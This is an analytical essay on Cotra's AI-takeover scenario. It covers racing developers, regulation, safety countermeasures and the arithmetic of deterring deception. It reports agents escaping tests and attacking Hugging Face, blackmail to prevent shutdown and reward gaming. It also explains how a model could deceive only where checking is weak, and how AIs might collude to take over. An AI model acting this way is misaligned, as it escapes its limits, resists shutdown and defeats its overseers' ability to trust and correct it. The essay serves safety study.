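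Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. He had taken Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to about 50, but after reading about the 14 days, he revised that to 85, and he wants the car to stop (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but would also pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

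These small delays came while AI progress was accelerating rapidly. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the speedup came from AI itself. Even if a six-week delay stopped all progress, a company moving at twice its old pace would still do in a year what used to take about 1.8 years. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably be able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers at some point in 2027. That forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it is conditional in the same way as Cotra's. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

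Amodei rejects a full stop to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Such a promise depends on the company's ability to notice that something is wrong. Magma could sincerely make the same promise and still race, because its tests all look reassuring and it never comes to believe that it should stop.

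### What governments can stop

Governments could slow developers that won't slow down voluntarily. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration, citing security, asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer.

This was part of a wider change, which Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare calls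 the result a licensing system in practice.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also had formal powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers in August in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

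These powers mostly apply when a model reaches the market, while the racing assumption is about how far developers go in training. A company that fears losing customers in Europe or America may be more careful earlier, but a company barred from selling a model could keep using it to build the next one. Within two weeks of the reported request about GPT-5.6, OpenAI was using GPT-5.6 Sol in the internal experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack. In Europe, some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers this sort of testing.

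Amodei wants American legislation to go further and let the government block training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this but expects bitter arguments over particular decisions because the science of assessing such risks is immature. A government with this power could stop every developer under its authority at the same level, so none of them would gain by continuing alone. Until governments have this power and use it, the companies mainly decide whether to stop below the dangerous level.

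### The antitrust suit

If no company wants to slow down alone, companies could slow down together. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the leading laboratories, with governments changing the laboratories' incentives and helping with monitoring. But agreements between rivals to produce less may violate competition law.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to permit talks about safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

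The allegation doesn't prove that the companies agreed on anything, and their conduct in the following months looks more like separate decisions. OpenAI paused after its own accident, and Anthropic chose its own date for delaying its training. The suit could still make lawyers wary of the joint commitments that would do most to relieve the pressure to race. A company can slow down by itself with little antitrust risk, but it gives up part of its lead.

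### What evidence would settle the matter

No developer has yet faced the decisive choice, which is whether to train a model able to defeat humanity once it can. Until one does, evidence has to come from smaller, similar decisions.

The strongest evidence against racing would be a developer that stopped at a capability level it had named in advance, because it lacked the safety results it had said it needed to go further, and stayed there while a competitor took the lead. None of the pauses of 2026 came close to this. If a developer instead raised the level when it got there, or declared the results good enough after missing its own target, that would be strong evidence of racing.

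Anthropic's delay could provide a modest test of whether developers race as assumed in January 2027. If the company extends the delay because its alignment work has fallen short, it will have put a safety standard ahead of its schedule for a second time. If training begins on time, outsiders will learn little unless they know what the standard was and who checked that it was met.

They would also need to know what work had stopped. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of initial training and moved its computers to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Chinese internet users raised a similar doubt about OpenAI in August, asking whether companies would start using safety as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Another commenter on Anthropic's delay expected an employee to expose such a deception. A better safeguard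 would be to let independent assessors see records of how much computing power each project used before, during and after a pause.

Even if one company honestly paused, other developers might not. Rejecting the racing assumption for the whole world would require evidence that every developer able to reach the dangerous level had stopped below it. A verified agreement covering training and internal use could provide that evidence. Evidence for the assumption is easier to find, since a single capable developer passing its own stopping point would be enough.

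## What else the scenario holds fixed

The story of Alex simplifies more than developers' racing, training methods and safety work. Magma trains a single general-purpose model from scratch in one giant run. The model stays in the lab until Magma deploys it, and then it transforms a world that AI has barely changed. Cotra thought events were very unlikely to follow this exact course, but claimed that a more realistic story would reach the same conclusion unless the realism changed one of the three assumptions. (Karnofsky's nearcast keeps several of the same simplifications.)

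The claim would be wrong if some other feature of the real world made a takeover unlikely even when developers raced, scaled up HFDT and made only a naive safety effort.

| | The story of Alex | What Cotra expected | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One run from scratch | Years of training that builds on deployed predecessors | Large initial runs, then further training |
| Type of model | One general scientist | More division of labor among models | General-purpose agents |
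| Lab and deployment | A clean break | No real line between them | Formal stages at OpenAI, but agents have escaped from tests and training |
| World at deployment | Research about as fast as in 2022 | AI has already sped up research | AI is already speeding up AI research |
| Pace afterwards | Decades of innovation in months | Slower progress | Not yet known |

### One model, trained from scratch

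Cotra had Magma train Alex from scratch mainly to make the training easier to explain. If Alex instead began by imitating a model already in use, it would pick up that model's habits. These could matter a great deal, because reinforcement learning strengthens only behavior that a model sometimes tries. If the earlier model often gamed its own training, Alex would start with that habit, and reinforcement learning could strengthen it.

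An honest predecessor would have the opposite effect. Alex might then stay honest even though Magma raced and did only basic safety work, so Cotra's claim is a little too strong. But Redwood Research found that current systems routinely take shortcuts to score well, so they are unlikely to set an honest example.

Dividing the work among specialized models would be a bigger change. The researcher Eric Drexler has proposed Comprehensive AI Services, in which many models share the work and none can plan well outside a narrow field, so no single model would be equipped to plot a takeover. Cotra thought that baseline HFDT would very likely produce general planners anyway, and so far the simple story has been closer to the truth than her own expectation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could write code, find security holes, reason about how OpenAI would score them and organize with one another.

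### The line between lab and deployment

Cotra left out the possibility that Alex would escape during training, though she thought it was plausible and acknowledged that the omission made the story safer than reality. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and another agent got onto the public internet during training.

Learning after release could blur the line further. Researchers who study this possibility point out that developers now have the advantage of applying safety measures last, because they finish training a model, test it and release the version they tested. If the model keeps learning on the job, customers will eventually use a version that nobody tested, and it will have learned from work that nobody chose with safety in mind. The researchers compare this to people who are paid by the hour and gradually become less honest about how they spend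 their time. Cotra's story already includes some of this, since Magma keeps training the copies of Alex after deployment.

One benefit of a leaky boundary is that models may cause alarming incidents while they are still too weak to take over. OpenAI added many safeguards after the Hugging Face attack. A developer making only a naive effort would have penalized the agents and carried on. Cotra's claim holds up here because the warning reduces the risk only by changing the safety effort.

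### Supervision by models nearly as capable as Alex

Cotra named one important possible exception. If several models almost as intelligent as Alex already existed, people might use them to supervise Alex, and the models might do this better than humans would.

In the earlier example, gaming earned more reward than honesty only if evaluators caught fewer than one deception in ten. Suppose human evaluators catch one in twenty and an AI supervisor catches one in five. Honesty would then earn more reward with the AI supervisor. Magma could add such a supervisor without abandoning the baseline, which includes simple kinds of AI assistance.

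But Alex could save its deceptions for cases it expected the supervisor to miss. A good average detection rate would then give Magma false confidence.

Cotra also thought it would be far from straightforward to turn the basic idea into a strategy that would stop Alex from playing the training game. She noted that the strategy needs quite capable supervisors, and that developers might have little time between building those supervisors and building models too capable to control.

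Cotra discussed debate and amplification in the post's *Appendices*. She knew of no working way to break a question such as whether an action is honest and harmless into parts that people could judge confidently. The only systematic experiment on debate she knew of used people in place of models and found that dishonest debaters often had a winning strategy. Even a method that worked might need more computing power or data than baseline HFDT, which would tempt companies to cut corners.

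*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* adds that we need a separate argument for using a system less capable than humans to control a complicated superhuman one. Without that argument, the fact that many weaker systems are controllable is no reassurance about the system that comes after them.

The supervisors' motives are another problem, since the supervisors would probably be trained in much the same way as Alex. Few of the OpenAI agents on the message board stayed out of the Hugging Face attack, but this is weak evidence about how real supervisors would act, because nobody had assigned those agents to police each other or rewarded them for it. Cotra mentioned training schemes that reward copies of a model for exposing each other's lies, but thought all of them required significant caution.

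This exception could lower the risk even if all three assumptions hold. It is more likely to help if progress is gradual, because a company that improves its models in small steps always has a slightly weaker model to check each new one.

### How quickly AI would change the world

Cotra thought that, without a deliberate slowdown, a galaxy-scale civilization would probably become feasible two to five years after Magma deployed millions of copies of Alex, rather than ten or more. One critic, responding to Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* in 2022, doubted that organizations could put so many digital workers to use that fast. A manager who suddenly received a million new employees would have to write job descriptions, set up a hierarchy and stop them from getting in each other's way. Turning research into products also takes time, because someone has to build and test physical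 designs, run clinical trials and satisfy regulators. In pharmaceuticals, this takes about 10 to 15 years.

In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for slow change, arguing that the use of AI in high-stakes decisions lags decades behind invention, largely because of safety concerns. In a reply, the AI Futures Project objected that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious. In one study, 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, even though hospitals may hesitate to install an official AI system for predicting sepsis. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

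These figures show how many people had tried the technology, not how much they used it for work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The AI Futures Project has a stronger argument about which users matter. In its own scenario, the crucial adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model for research without persuading hospitals or retooling factories. The group also denies that its forecast needs a sudden jump, because growth can be continuous and still very fast. (The face of Mount Everest is continuous too, it says, but you wouldn't want to ski down it.)

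Friction would therefore slow an AI that needed factories and a large share of the economy before it could take over. It would do much less to slow one that gained its power inside an AI company, or to make either AI behave better. Cotra similarly wasn't convinced that a gradual takeoff would be significantly safer, though she found a fast one scarier because it left less time to experiment on weaker models and develop safer training. The extra time in a gradual takeoff helps mainly if developers use it for safety work beyond the baseline's.

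### Rivalry between states

The critic of Karnofsky's essay also thought it left out geopolitics. In Karnofsky's example, training the first human-level system took about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. At 2021 prices of about one dollar per 10¹⁷ operations, that would cost $10 trillion, or roughly a tenth of the world's annual output. Prices would fall by 2036, but the critic still expected governments to drive and pay for much of the work. Countries would fight over chips and raw materials, and might use their AI systems for weapons and surveillance before using them to cure diseases.

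Rivalry between countries mostly makes matters worse. A country that feared its rival would soon have such a system might attack first, or rush to build its own with less attention to safety. It might also move its AI research to fortified sites with their own power supply, like the closed cities of the Soviet nuclear program. Karnofsky had wondered how AI systems would find a place safe from human interference, and in this version governments would build one for them. The critic was not confident in these views and still found a takeover plausible, but did not think it required hundreds of millions of AI copies.

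### Whether gradual change makes compromise cheaper

A commenter on Gillen and Barnett's essay thought their argument depended on AI going abruptly from near-helplessness to almost unlimited power. If AI systems instead gained power slowly, the commenter suggested, they might do better for a long period by trading with humans and each other than by fighting.

Suppose an AI system can expect to control 60% of the world's resources by obeying the law. A takeover would give it everything if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. If the system cares only about its expected share, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. If its lawful share rises to 95%, it needs a chance above 95%. As its lawful share grows, the system has more to lose from a failed takeover, though its chance of success is probably rising as well.

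The commenter thought AI systems would have other reasons to respect human property. Each system would eventually face newer and better models, and might want laws that protected older systems from stronger ones. Similarly, societies don't usually confiscate the wealth of people over 80, partly because everyone else would worry that their own wealth could be taken next.

Gillen and Barnett's side denied relying on an abrupt change. An AI system that could automate science might obey the law at first because it had to, and gather trust and power until it could break the law safely. AI systems could also cooperate to disempower humans and divide everything among themselves. Eventually, humans would have almost nothing to offer in trade, and the materials in their cities might be worth more than their labor. Another participant thought the situation Gillen and Barnett describe was about 70%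 likely to end in violent conflict.

The objection lowers the risk of violence without changing Cotra's three assumptions, because it concerns what a capable AI system would choose to do. It is less reassuring about control. The commenter imagined AI systems owning 99.99% of the universe while every human became many times richer than today. Most people would much prefer that to a massacre, but humans might still be unable to take back control.

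### Defenses that stand still

The scenario gives Alex, Magma's model, extraordinary new technology and leaves everyone else roughly where they were in 2022. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to the same feature in AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario's worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In mid-2030 it silently infects almost everyone with biological weapons, then triggers them with a chemical spray.

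In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin pointed out that the scenario also has cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors. He suggested that better air might cut the spread of disease by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3, and a crude boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, near the top of his overall estimate of 10 to 20.

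Buterin thought this would stop even measles. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so dividing that number by 18 would be just about enough, but dividing it by 10 would not. An AI system might also design something that spreads more easily than measles. Buterin thought a high chance of an attack even partly failing might deter an already powerful AI, though he didn't promise humans a clean victory.

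He was also more optimistic than most experts about computer security, because developers could eventually use AI to find the bugs in critical software before releasing it. He wanted people to have AI assistants loyal to them to protect against manipulation, starting with politicians, civil servants and other important decision-makers. His defenses work only if Consensus-1 does not already control local security forces, cannot hack every country's defenses at once, and has not persuaded people that they needn't defend themselves.

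Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, conceded that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, and that slower progress would leave more room for defense. But he doubted that a trustworthy second-strongest AI would exist. He expected the leading companies to have merged with their rivals or driven them out of business by that stage. He also feared that a defender six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but at least one would still need an AI it could trust, and making it trustworthy might take more than three months.

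By late 2026 the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, which gives Buterin's argument some support. But having few companies also means having few models. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo reasoned that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thought six months might not matter much, since an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. To catch an AI that was deliberately neglecting defense, he suggested asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects, getting a separate list from human experts, and being suspicious if the AI missed a great idea. Kokotajlo doubted people would agree on what an omission proved. The AI could run plenty of impressive defensive projects and leave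 out only the ones that would stop it.

They also disagreed about whether AI systems would side with each other. Lukas Finnveden expected several misaligned superintelligences to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't inform on the others in return for a reward, since humans could use courts and contracts to make their promises credible. Finnveden favored offering such deals, but thought humans were less than 50% likely to offer a large share of future resources, even if that would prevent a takeover. The AI Futures Project similarly holds that there is no defense if the attacker's and the defender's AI are both misaligned, though it allows that defense might work if only some AIs are.

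The main difficulty in applying Buterin's objection to Cotra's forecast is that Cotra's argument applies to the defenders' models as well as to Alex if every company trains its models by baseline HFDT with a naive safety effort. In that case, better defenses help only if some of those models are trustworthy, or if the untrustworthy ones fail to cooperate.

The racing assumption also limits the force of the objection. Under that assumption, developers continue until their models could defeat all of humanity combined, despite whatever defenses humanity has by then. Stronger defenses would postpone that point, perhaps by years, but developers who kept going would still reach it unless defenses always improved as fast as the models did. In that case, Cotra's forecast would not apply.

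Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write out his alternative in a few pages, showing who builds the defenses, when, and why the leading AI fails to stop them. Kokotajlo's group has since written a scenario in which governments do respond. As Lawfare described it on a podcast, the United States and China become extremely open about their AI research to avoid a race.

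## What the baseline shows countermeasures must achieve

By late 2026 the leading developers had gone beyond the baseline's safety assumption, which Cotra had never believed. The baseline is still worth studying, mainly because it shows what countermeasures must achieve. Similarly, an engineer designing a flood wall first works out how high the river would rise without one, even if the town is certain to build something.

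In the post's introduction, Cotra says she describes the risk without countermeasures first to establish "what safety efforts should be looking to accomplish". This defense works only if the scenario yields specific requirements, since "prevent takeover" is too vague to guide research. The most useful material is in the post's *Appendices*, where Cotra considers six basic measures that Magma might use on Alex. She thinks each would improve Alex's behavior and change the training game, but none would remove Alex's reason for playing it.

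### The six basic measures

Magma could start by hiring better evaluators. Suppose Alex answers questions for people who believe the Earth is flat, while people who know it is round grade its honesty. Alex then earns more reward by correcting the flat-Earthers than by agreeing with them. Cotra extends this idea by having sixth graders grade Alex's conversations with third graders, ninth graders grade its conversations with sixth graders, and so on, in the hope that Alex learns to be honest in case somebody better informed is grading. This would stop some kinds of deception, but Alex would know roughly who the best available evaluators are and could behave as if they were always grading, and honesty would still reduce its reward where even those evaluators are wrong.

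Changing Alex's instructions takes less work. GPT-3 tended to answer more accurately when its prompt described it as a wise and knowledgeable adviser, and less accurately when a question contained bad spelling and grammar. Magma could similarly ask Alex to act as a very wise and ethical person would after long thought. Cotra allows that this might improve Alex's behavior on the surface. But ordinary people would grade the result, so Alex would get the highest reward for doing what they imagine a wise and ethical person would do.

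Requiring Alex to justify its actions works best where evidence is easy to get and decisive. A mathematician can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. In economics, policy and parts of biology, even rigorous studies leave room for several interpretations, and evaluators can be wrong about both the facts and what counts as good evidence. For example, the medieval Church would have let scripture or a papal declaration settle a conflict between sources. Cotra knows of nobody who sincerely believes that the most persuasive papers are reliably the most correct. Charlotte Siegmann and Eli Lifland, who wrote a commentary on Karnofsky's ideas for making a model like Alex safe, had a similar doubt about OpenAI's experiment with model-written criticisms. People found more flaws in summaries with the model's help, but Siegmann and Lifland saw no evidence that it helped people tell better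 summaries from worse ones.

More varied training addresses a different fault. In one experiment that Cotra describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a gem in a maze, but the gem was always yellow, so the agent learned to go after yellow objects. Gems of many colors would probably have taught it to look for gems. Evaluators with varied politics, knowledge and biases might similarly teach Alex to be honest, because catering to any one bias would not always score well. Cotra grants that this could partly work, since a model that can't tell whether a conservative or a liberal is grading has less reason to slant its answer. But nearly everyone likes flattery, and biases that everyone shares don't cancel out. Variety could also make things worse. With a narrow range of tasks, Magma could conceivably ensure that honesty always scored well, and Alex could get by on simple habits. A wide,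 unpredictable range favors a model that works out what will score well on each new task.

Cotra compares the staged temptations of adversarial training to sting operations. She expects them to prevent some fraud and hacking that Alex could have got away with, because Alex can't perfectly tell real opportunities from staged ones. But people can stage only what they understand. AlphaGo has learned things about Go that no human knows. If Alex learns comparable things about computers, it may be able to tell that some opportunities are real because its trainers could not have invented them.

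Finally, Magma can train out faults as people discover them, including by retroactively lowering the reward. This deals with the faults people saw, but Cotra thinks it also teaches Alex that what matters is the final recorded reward, after all corrections. Alex would then avoid misconduct that people might uncover later, but would have no new reason to avoid misconduct they will never uncover.

| Basic measure | What it fixes | What a countermeasure must add |
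|---|---|---|
| Better feedback | Deception that well-informed people can see through | Supervision that stays accurate where the model knows more than any evaluator |
| Changed instructions | Misunderstandings about what people want | A way to tell whether the model follows the instruction or only the evaluators' idea of it |
| Required justifications | False claims in fields with decisive proofs or tests | Judgments that favor true arguments over persuasive ones in other fields |
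| More diverse training | Habits that suit one narrow setting or one kind of evaluator | Protection against errors that nearly all evaluators share |
| Adversarial training | Misconduct in situations that people can stage | Good behavior in situations that people could not have staged |
| Training out observed faults | The faults that people discover | Removal of the cause, so that undiscovered faults disappear too |

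The last column is mostly inference from Cotra's argument, though for adversarial training she herself names two possible solutions, which are to keep up with everything new that Alex learns or to find a way to read its intentions. Better behavior on ordinary tests is not one of the six requirements, and Cotra expected the basic measures to deliver it anyway. If a company announces that a new technique has cut misconduct on its tests by 90%, the technique may still meet none of the requirements.

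### Measures beyond the baseline

Cotra also listed measures that might do more, several of which correspond to rows of the table. Magma could train evaluators to resist manipulation and to reward honest procedures more than good results. Researchers could learn to select models for their motives by examining the models' internal computation. Developers could have different kinds of models watch each other. Some would predict what datacenter security cameras or newspapers would show if a takeover were under way, and others would be rewarded for exposing takeover plans. Developers could also train only models too weak to take control, and use those models to help make stronger ones safe.

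The requirements make a proposal's flaws easier to see. Lifland doubted that rewarding procedures would make a very advanced model much easier to supervise. A model can learn to write plans that look good to a supervisor, just as it can with results. If Lifland is right, rewarding procedures has the same weakness as hiring better evaluators.

The scenario has also prompted ideas that were not on Cotra's list. Starting from the way Alex takes over, *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers a model that is partly motivated by reward while doing safety research that people can't closely follow. It compares this model to a hungry dog that has found a spilled stash of food and so has little interest in helping its trainer. It proposes satisfying the model's preferences that take few resources to satisfy, so that the model can concentrate on the research instead of its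 reward if it is inclined to. This would weaken the model's motive for gaming even if detection didn't improve.

### How much detection would deter gaming

Several of the requirements depend on catching deception, so it matters how often supervisors have to catch it. In the earlier example, an honest answer earned 0.9, a successful deception earned 1.0, and a failed one earned 0. Gaming paid if evaluators caught fewer than one deception in ten. Now suppose that a failed deception earns −10. If the chance of detection is q, gaming earns on average

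(1 − q) × 1.0 + q × (−10) = 1 − 11q.

This is more than 0.9 only if q is below 0.1/11, or about 0.9%. Supervisors could therefore remove the advantage of gaming by catching one deception in a hundred.

This requirement is harder to meet than it seems, because the calculation treats every opportunity as equally risky. A model that knows its evaluators well can deceive them only when detection is unlikely. Suppose that in a tenth of its opportunities people check closely and would catch 19.1% of deceptions, while in the rest checking is difficult and they would catch 0.1%. The average chance of detection is 2%, more than twice the threshold.

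| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always be honest | 0.90 |
| Game every opportunity | 0.78 |
| Game only where checking is difficult | 0.98 |

Under the selective strategy, Magma would catch a deception in only about one of every 1,100 opportunities, and might well conclude that its penalties were working. The detection rate therefore has to be above 0.9% in every kind of case the model can tell apart, not just on average.

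Supervisors can achieve this by catching more deceptions in the difficult cases, or by keeping the model from knowing which cases are difficult. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* considers a version of the second approach, in which the tester hides whether a task is real. It argues that standard tests fall short if a model understands its situation, because a misaligned model with real-world goals will feign good behavior during the test. In the example, a model that couldn't tell which cases were difficult would face a 2% chance of detection in every case, and honesty would earn it more than deception.

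Cotra points out that even perfect deterrence, which removes every opportunity to gain reward through dishonesty, would only make honesty as well rewarded as playing the training game. A model that plays the game behaves honestly wherever honesty is rewarded, so it would receive as much reward as a truly honest model, or slightly less if the extra reasoning hurts its performance. The rewards would give developers no reason to expect one model over the other, and the two might behave very differently after deployment.

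### The dispute over small chances of detection

The month after Cotra's post, Karnofsky (2022) argued in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* that even a small increase in the odds of catching deception could greatly lower what a model gains from it, so Magma's supervision would not have to be perfect. He also suggested especially large penalties for the kinds of misconduct that are hardest to catch. With the numbers above, raising the detection rate from 0.5% to 1% lowers the average reward for gaming from 0.945 to 0.89, just enough to make honesty the better choice.

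Siegmann and Lifland objected that supervisors would also have to know which deceptions they tend to miss, and would have to avoid punishing honest behavior by mistake. In their example, supervisors believe they catch half of a certain kind of misconduct and set the penalty accordingly, but they actually catch only 5%. A model that knows about this error isn't deterred. A reward of −10 is low enough to deter gaming if supervisors catch 1% of deceptions, but if they catch only 0.1%, the reward has to be below −99.

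If supervisors choose an enormous penalty to be safe, even rare false accusations can make honest work worse for the model than doing nothing. Suppose a model receives −100 whenever supervisors think it has deceived them, and they wrongly accuse it in 1% of the cases where it was honest. Honest work then earns an average of 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 100, or about −0.11, while doing nothing earns 0. False accusations also weaken the deterrent. If supervisors accuse honest and deceptive work equally often, gaming earns more than honest work however large the penalty is, because the penalty falls equally on both.

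Siegmann and Lifland added that a model might not care about reward at all, in which case the threat of a large negative reward might not influence its choices. Cotra's *Appendices* partly answers this. A model with some other long-term goal may still want a high score on its record, because developers are then more likely to produce more models like it, which could pursue the same goal.

Karnofsky's claim is true of a model that can't tell safe opportunities from risky ones, if its supervisors rarely make false accusations. Alex can tell them apart, so Siegmann and Lifland have the stronger argument in this scenario. But Karnofsky was not relying on deterrence alone. He wanted supervision to stay "competitive" with the model, so that the model could rarely or never deceive its supervisors, and he wanted Magma to avoid building an untrusted system far more powerful than the ones it already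 understood. If the gap in ability became large enough, he expected nearly every other measure to fail. He also thought that when an intensive audit uncovered a problem, Magma should look for fundamental improvements to its methods and warn others, instead of just penalizing the behavior.

### Whether good behavior carries over

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the effects of alignment training spread, using fictional dilemmas in which models had sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing engineers to prevent a shutdown. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, all showing an assistant passing up the chance to misbehave. This reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% with examples in which the assistant was more likely to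 discuss its ethics and values.

The researchers then tried conversations that looked different from the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Three million tokens (fragments of text) of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples modeled on the test, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Misconduct was 19 times as common when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

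Training on near-copies of the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits, which supports Cotra's doubts about training out observed faults. Kutasov and colleagues call this training risky because it makes the remaining misconduct harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went through such training and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did in situations far from its training.

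The results from the advice conversations are more encouraging than Cotra's argument would suggest. Training on written examples is an ordinary technique, and here it improved behavior in situations very unlike the examples. But the researchers measured only behavior, and a model that had merely become better at predicting what ethical evaluators want to see would improve on the same tests. They could rule out one simple version of this, that the models recognized the blackmail scenario from their initial training, because both models in the main experiments had finished that training before Anthropic published the scenario.

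Only some training therefore carries over to new situations, and developers may not find out whether theirs does until a model reaches a situation that nobody tested.

### Tests that a model can recognize

A model might also recognize a test that it had never read about. Recognizing a test may not change how the model behaves, but the more often it happens, the less testers can learn from the model's score. In the detection example, the honest model and the selective one behave identically wherever people check closely, so both will get perfect scores if the selective one can tell that a test is one of those cases. Testers would have to see how a model behaves when it suspects nothing, which becomes harder as models get better at noticing tests.

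### How measures interact

Safety measures change what they are supposed to contain, just as a flood wall narrows the river and can raise the water. The wall may then have to be higher than the flood would have been without it. This is a problem for the defense of the baseline, because a measure may affect an otherwise unprotected model differently than it would alongside other measures.

Some measures work only in combination. Suppose that supervisors catch 0.1% of deceptions in the difficult cases, that failed deceptions receive a reward of −10, and that each of two new measures would quadruple the detection rate. Either measure alone raises the rate to 0.4%, and gaming still has a higher expected reward than honesty. Together they raise it to 1.6%, which is enough to remove that advantage. Someone who tested each measure separately against the baseline would have rejected both. In her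 appendix, Cotra considers the six basic measures one at a time. She also says that together they would leave Alex some opportunities to gain reward by gaming, but writes much less about how they would combine.

Other measures interfere with each other. Siegmann and Lifland consider a developer with two tools for examining a model's internal reasoning. If the developer trains the model until the first tool finds nothing wrong, the model may only have learned to reason in undesirable ways that the tool doesn't detect. They suggest reserving the second tool as a check, which helps only if it works very differently from the first. If the developer used both for training, it would have no independent check left. Training a model to pass a behavioral test likewise makes that test unreliable as a check.

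The baseline can show what a set of countermeasures must achieve overall, but it is a poor guide to how much any one of them contributes. To learn that, researchers would have to remove one countermeasure from a realistic combination and see what changed, as Kutasov and colleagues did with the steps of their procedure for writing advice.

### What follows if the baseline is wrong

Countermeasures designed for one cause of misbehavior may not prevent misbehavior that has a different cause. Cotra's requirements assume that evaluators make mistakes and that training rewards the model for exploiting them. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether something in the training of the Claude 4 models had encouraged blackmail, and concluded that this was not the main cause. The models' safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using software tools to act on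 its own. The researchers think that in the blackmail test, Claude fell back on its initial training on text and treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

If this explanation is right, correcting evaluators' mistakes would have done little about the blackmail. Stories in which AIs behaved well did help, but a developer would have found no reason in Cotra's table to write them. The blackmail was a much smaller problem than a takeover, and a more capable model might still misbehave for Cotra's reasons, but a developer who worked only from the baseline would have missed what caused the blackmail.

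Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* disputes another part of the account, the likelihood of deceptive alignment, which Carlsmith calls scheming. Wheaton thinks it depends heavily on the order in which a model develops certain properties, and that the dangerous orders are unlikely. Wheaton also thinks long-term goals and situational awareness are very unlikely to emerge during the initial training. Cotra, however, thinks Alex may well have strong situational awareness by then, because it will have read so many papers about machine learning. If Wheaton is right, developers could worry much less about a model that waits patiently for power. Most of the table would still apply, though, because Wheaton's argument doesn't cover models that pursue reward directly.

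The choice of countermeasures depends on whether a model pursues whatever training has rewarded or is scheming to help AI systems take over. One later commenter on Cotra's forecast thought that very basic measures might defeat the first kind of model, as long as people would recognize its dangerous actions as bad. The main measure would be to train another copy of the model to monitor for bad actions, using examples that people had labeled. A copy that also pursues what training rewarded has no particular reason to do this job badly, but a scheming copy does. The commenter attributed roughly half of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to scheming and half to other causes, so it would be dangerous to design the monitor for only one kind of model.

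## How to get from the baseline to a forecast

Cotra's claim becomes a forecast only when somebody adds two numbers that her post does not supply: the chance that the baseline will hold, and the risk of takeover if it doesn't. The overall probability is then

P(takeover) = P(baseline) × P(takeover if the baseline holds) + P(no baseline) × P(takeover if it doesn't hold).

Suppose the risk is 60% under the baseline and 10% otherwise. These figures and the results in this table are only illustrations.

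| Chance of the baseline | Contribution from the baseline | Contribution from all other cases | Overall chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 18% | 7% | 25% |
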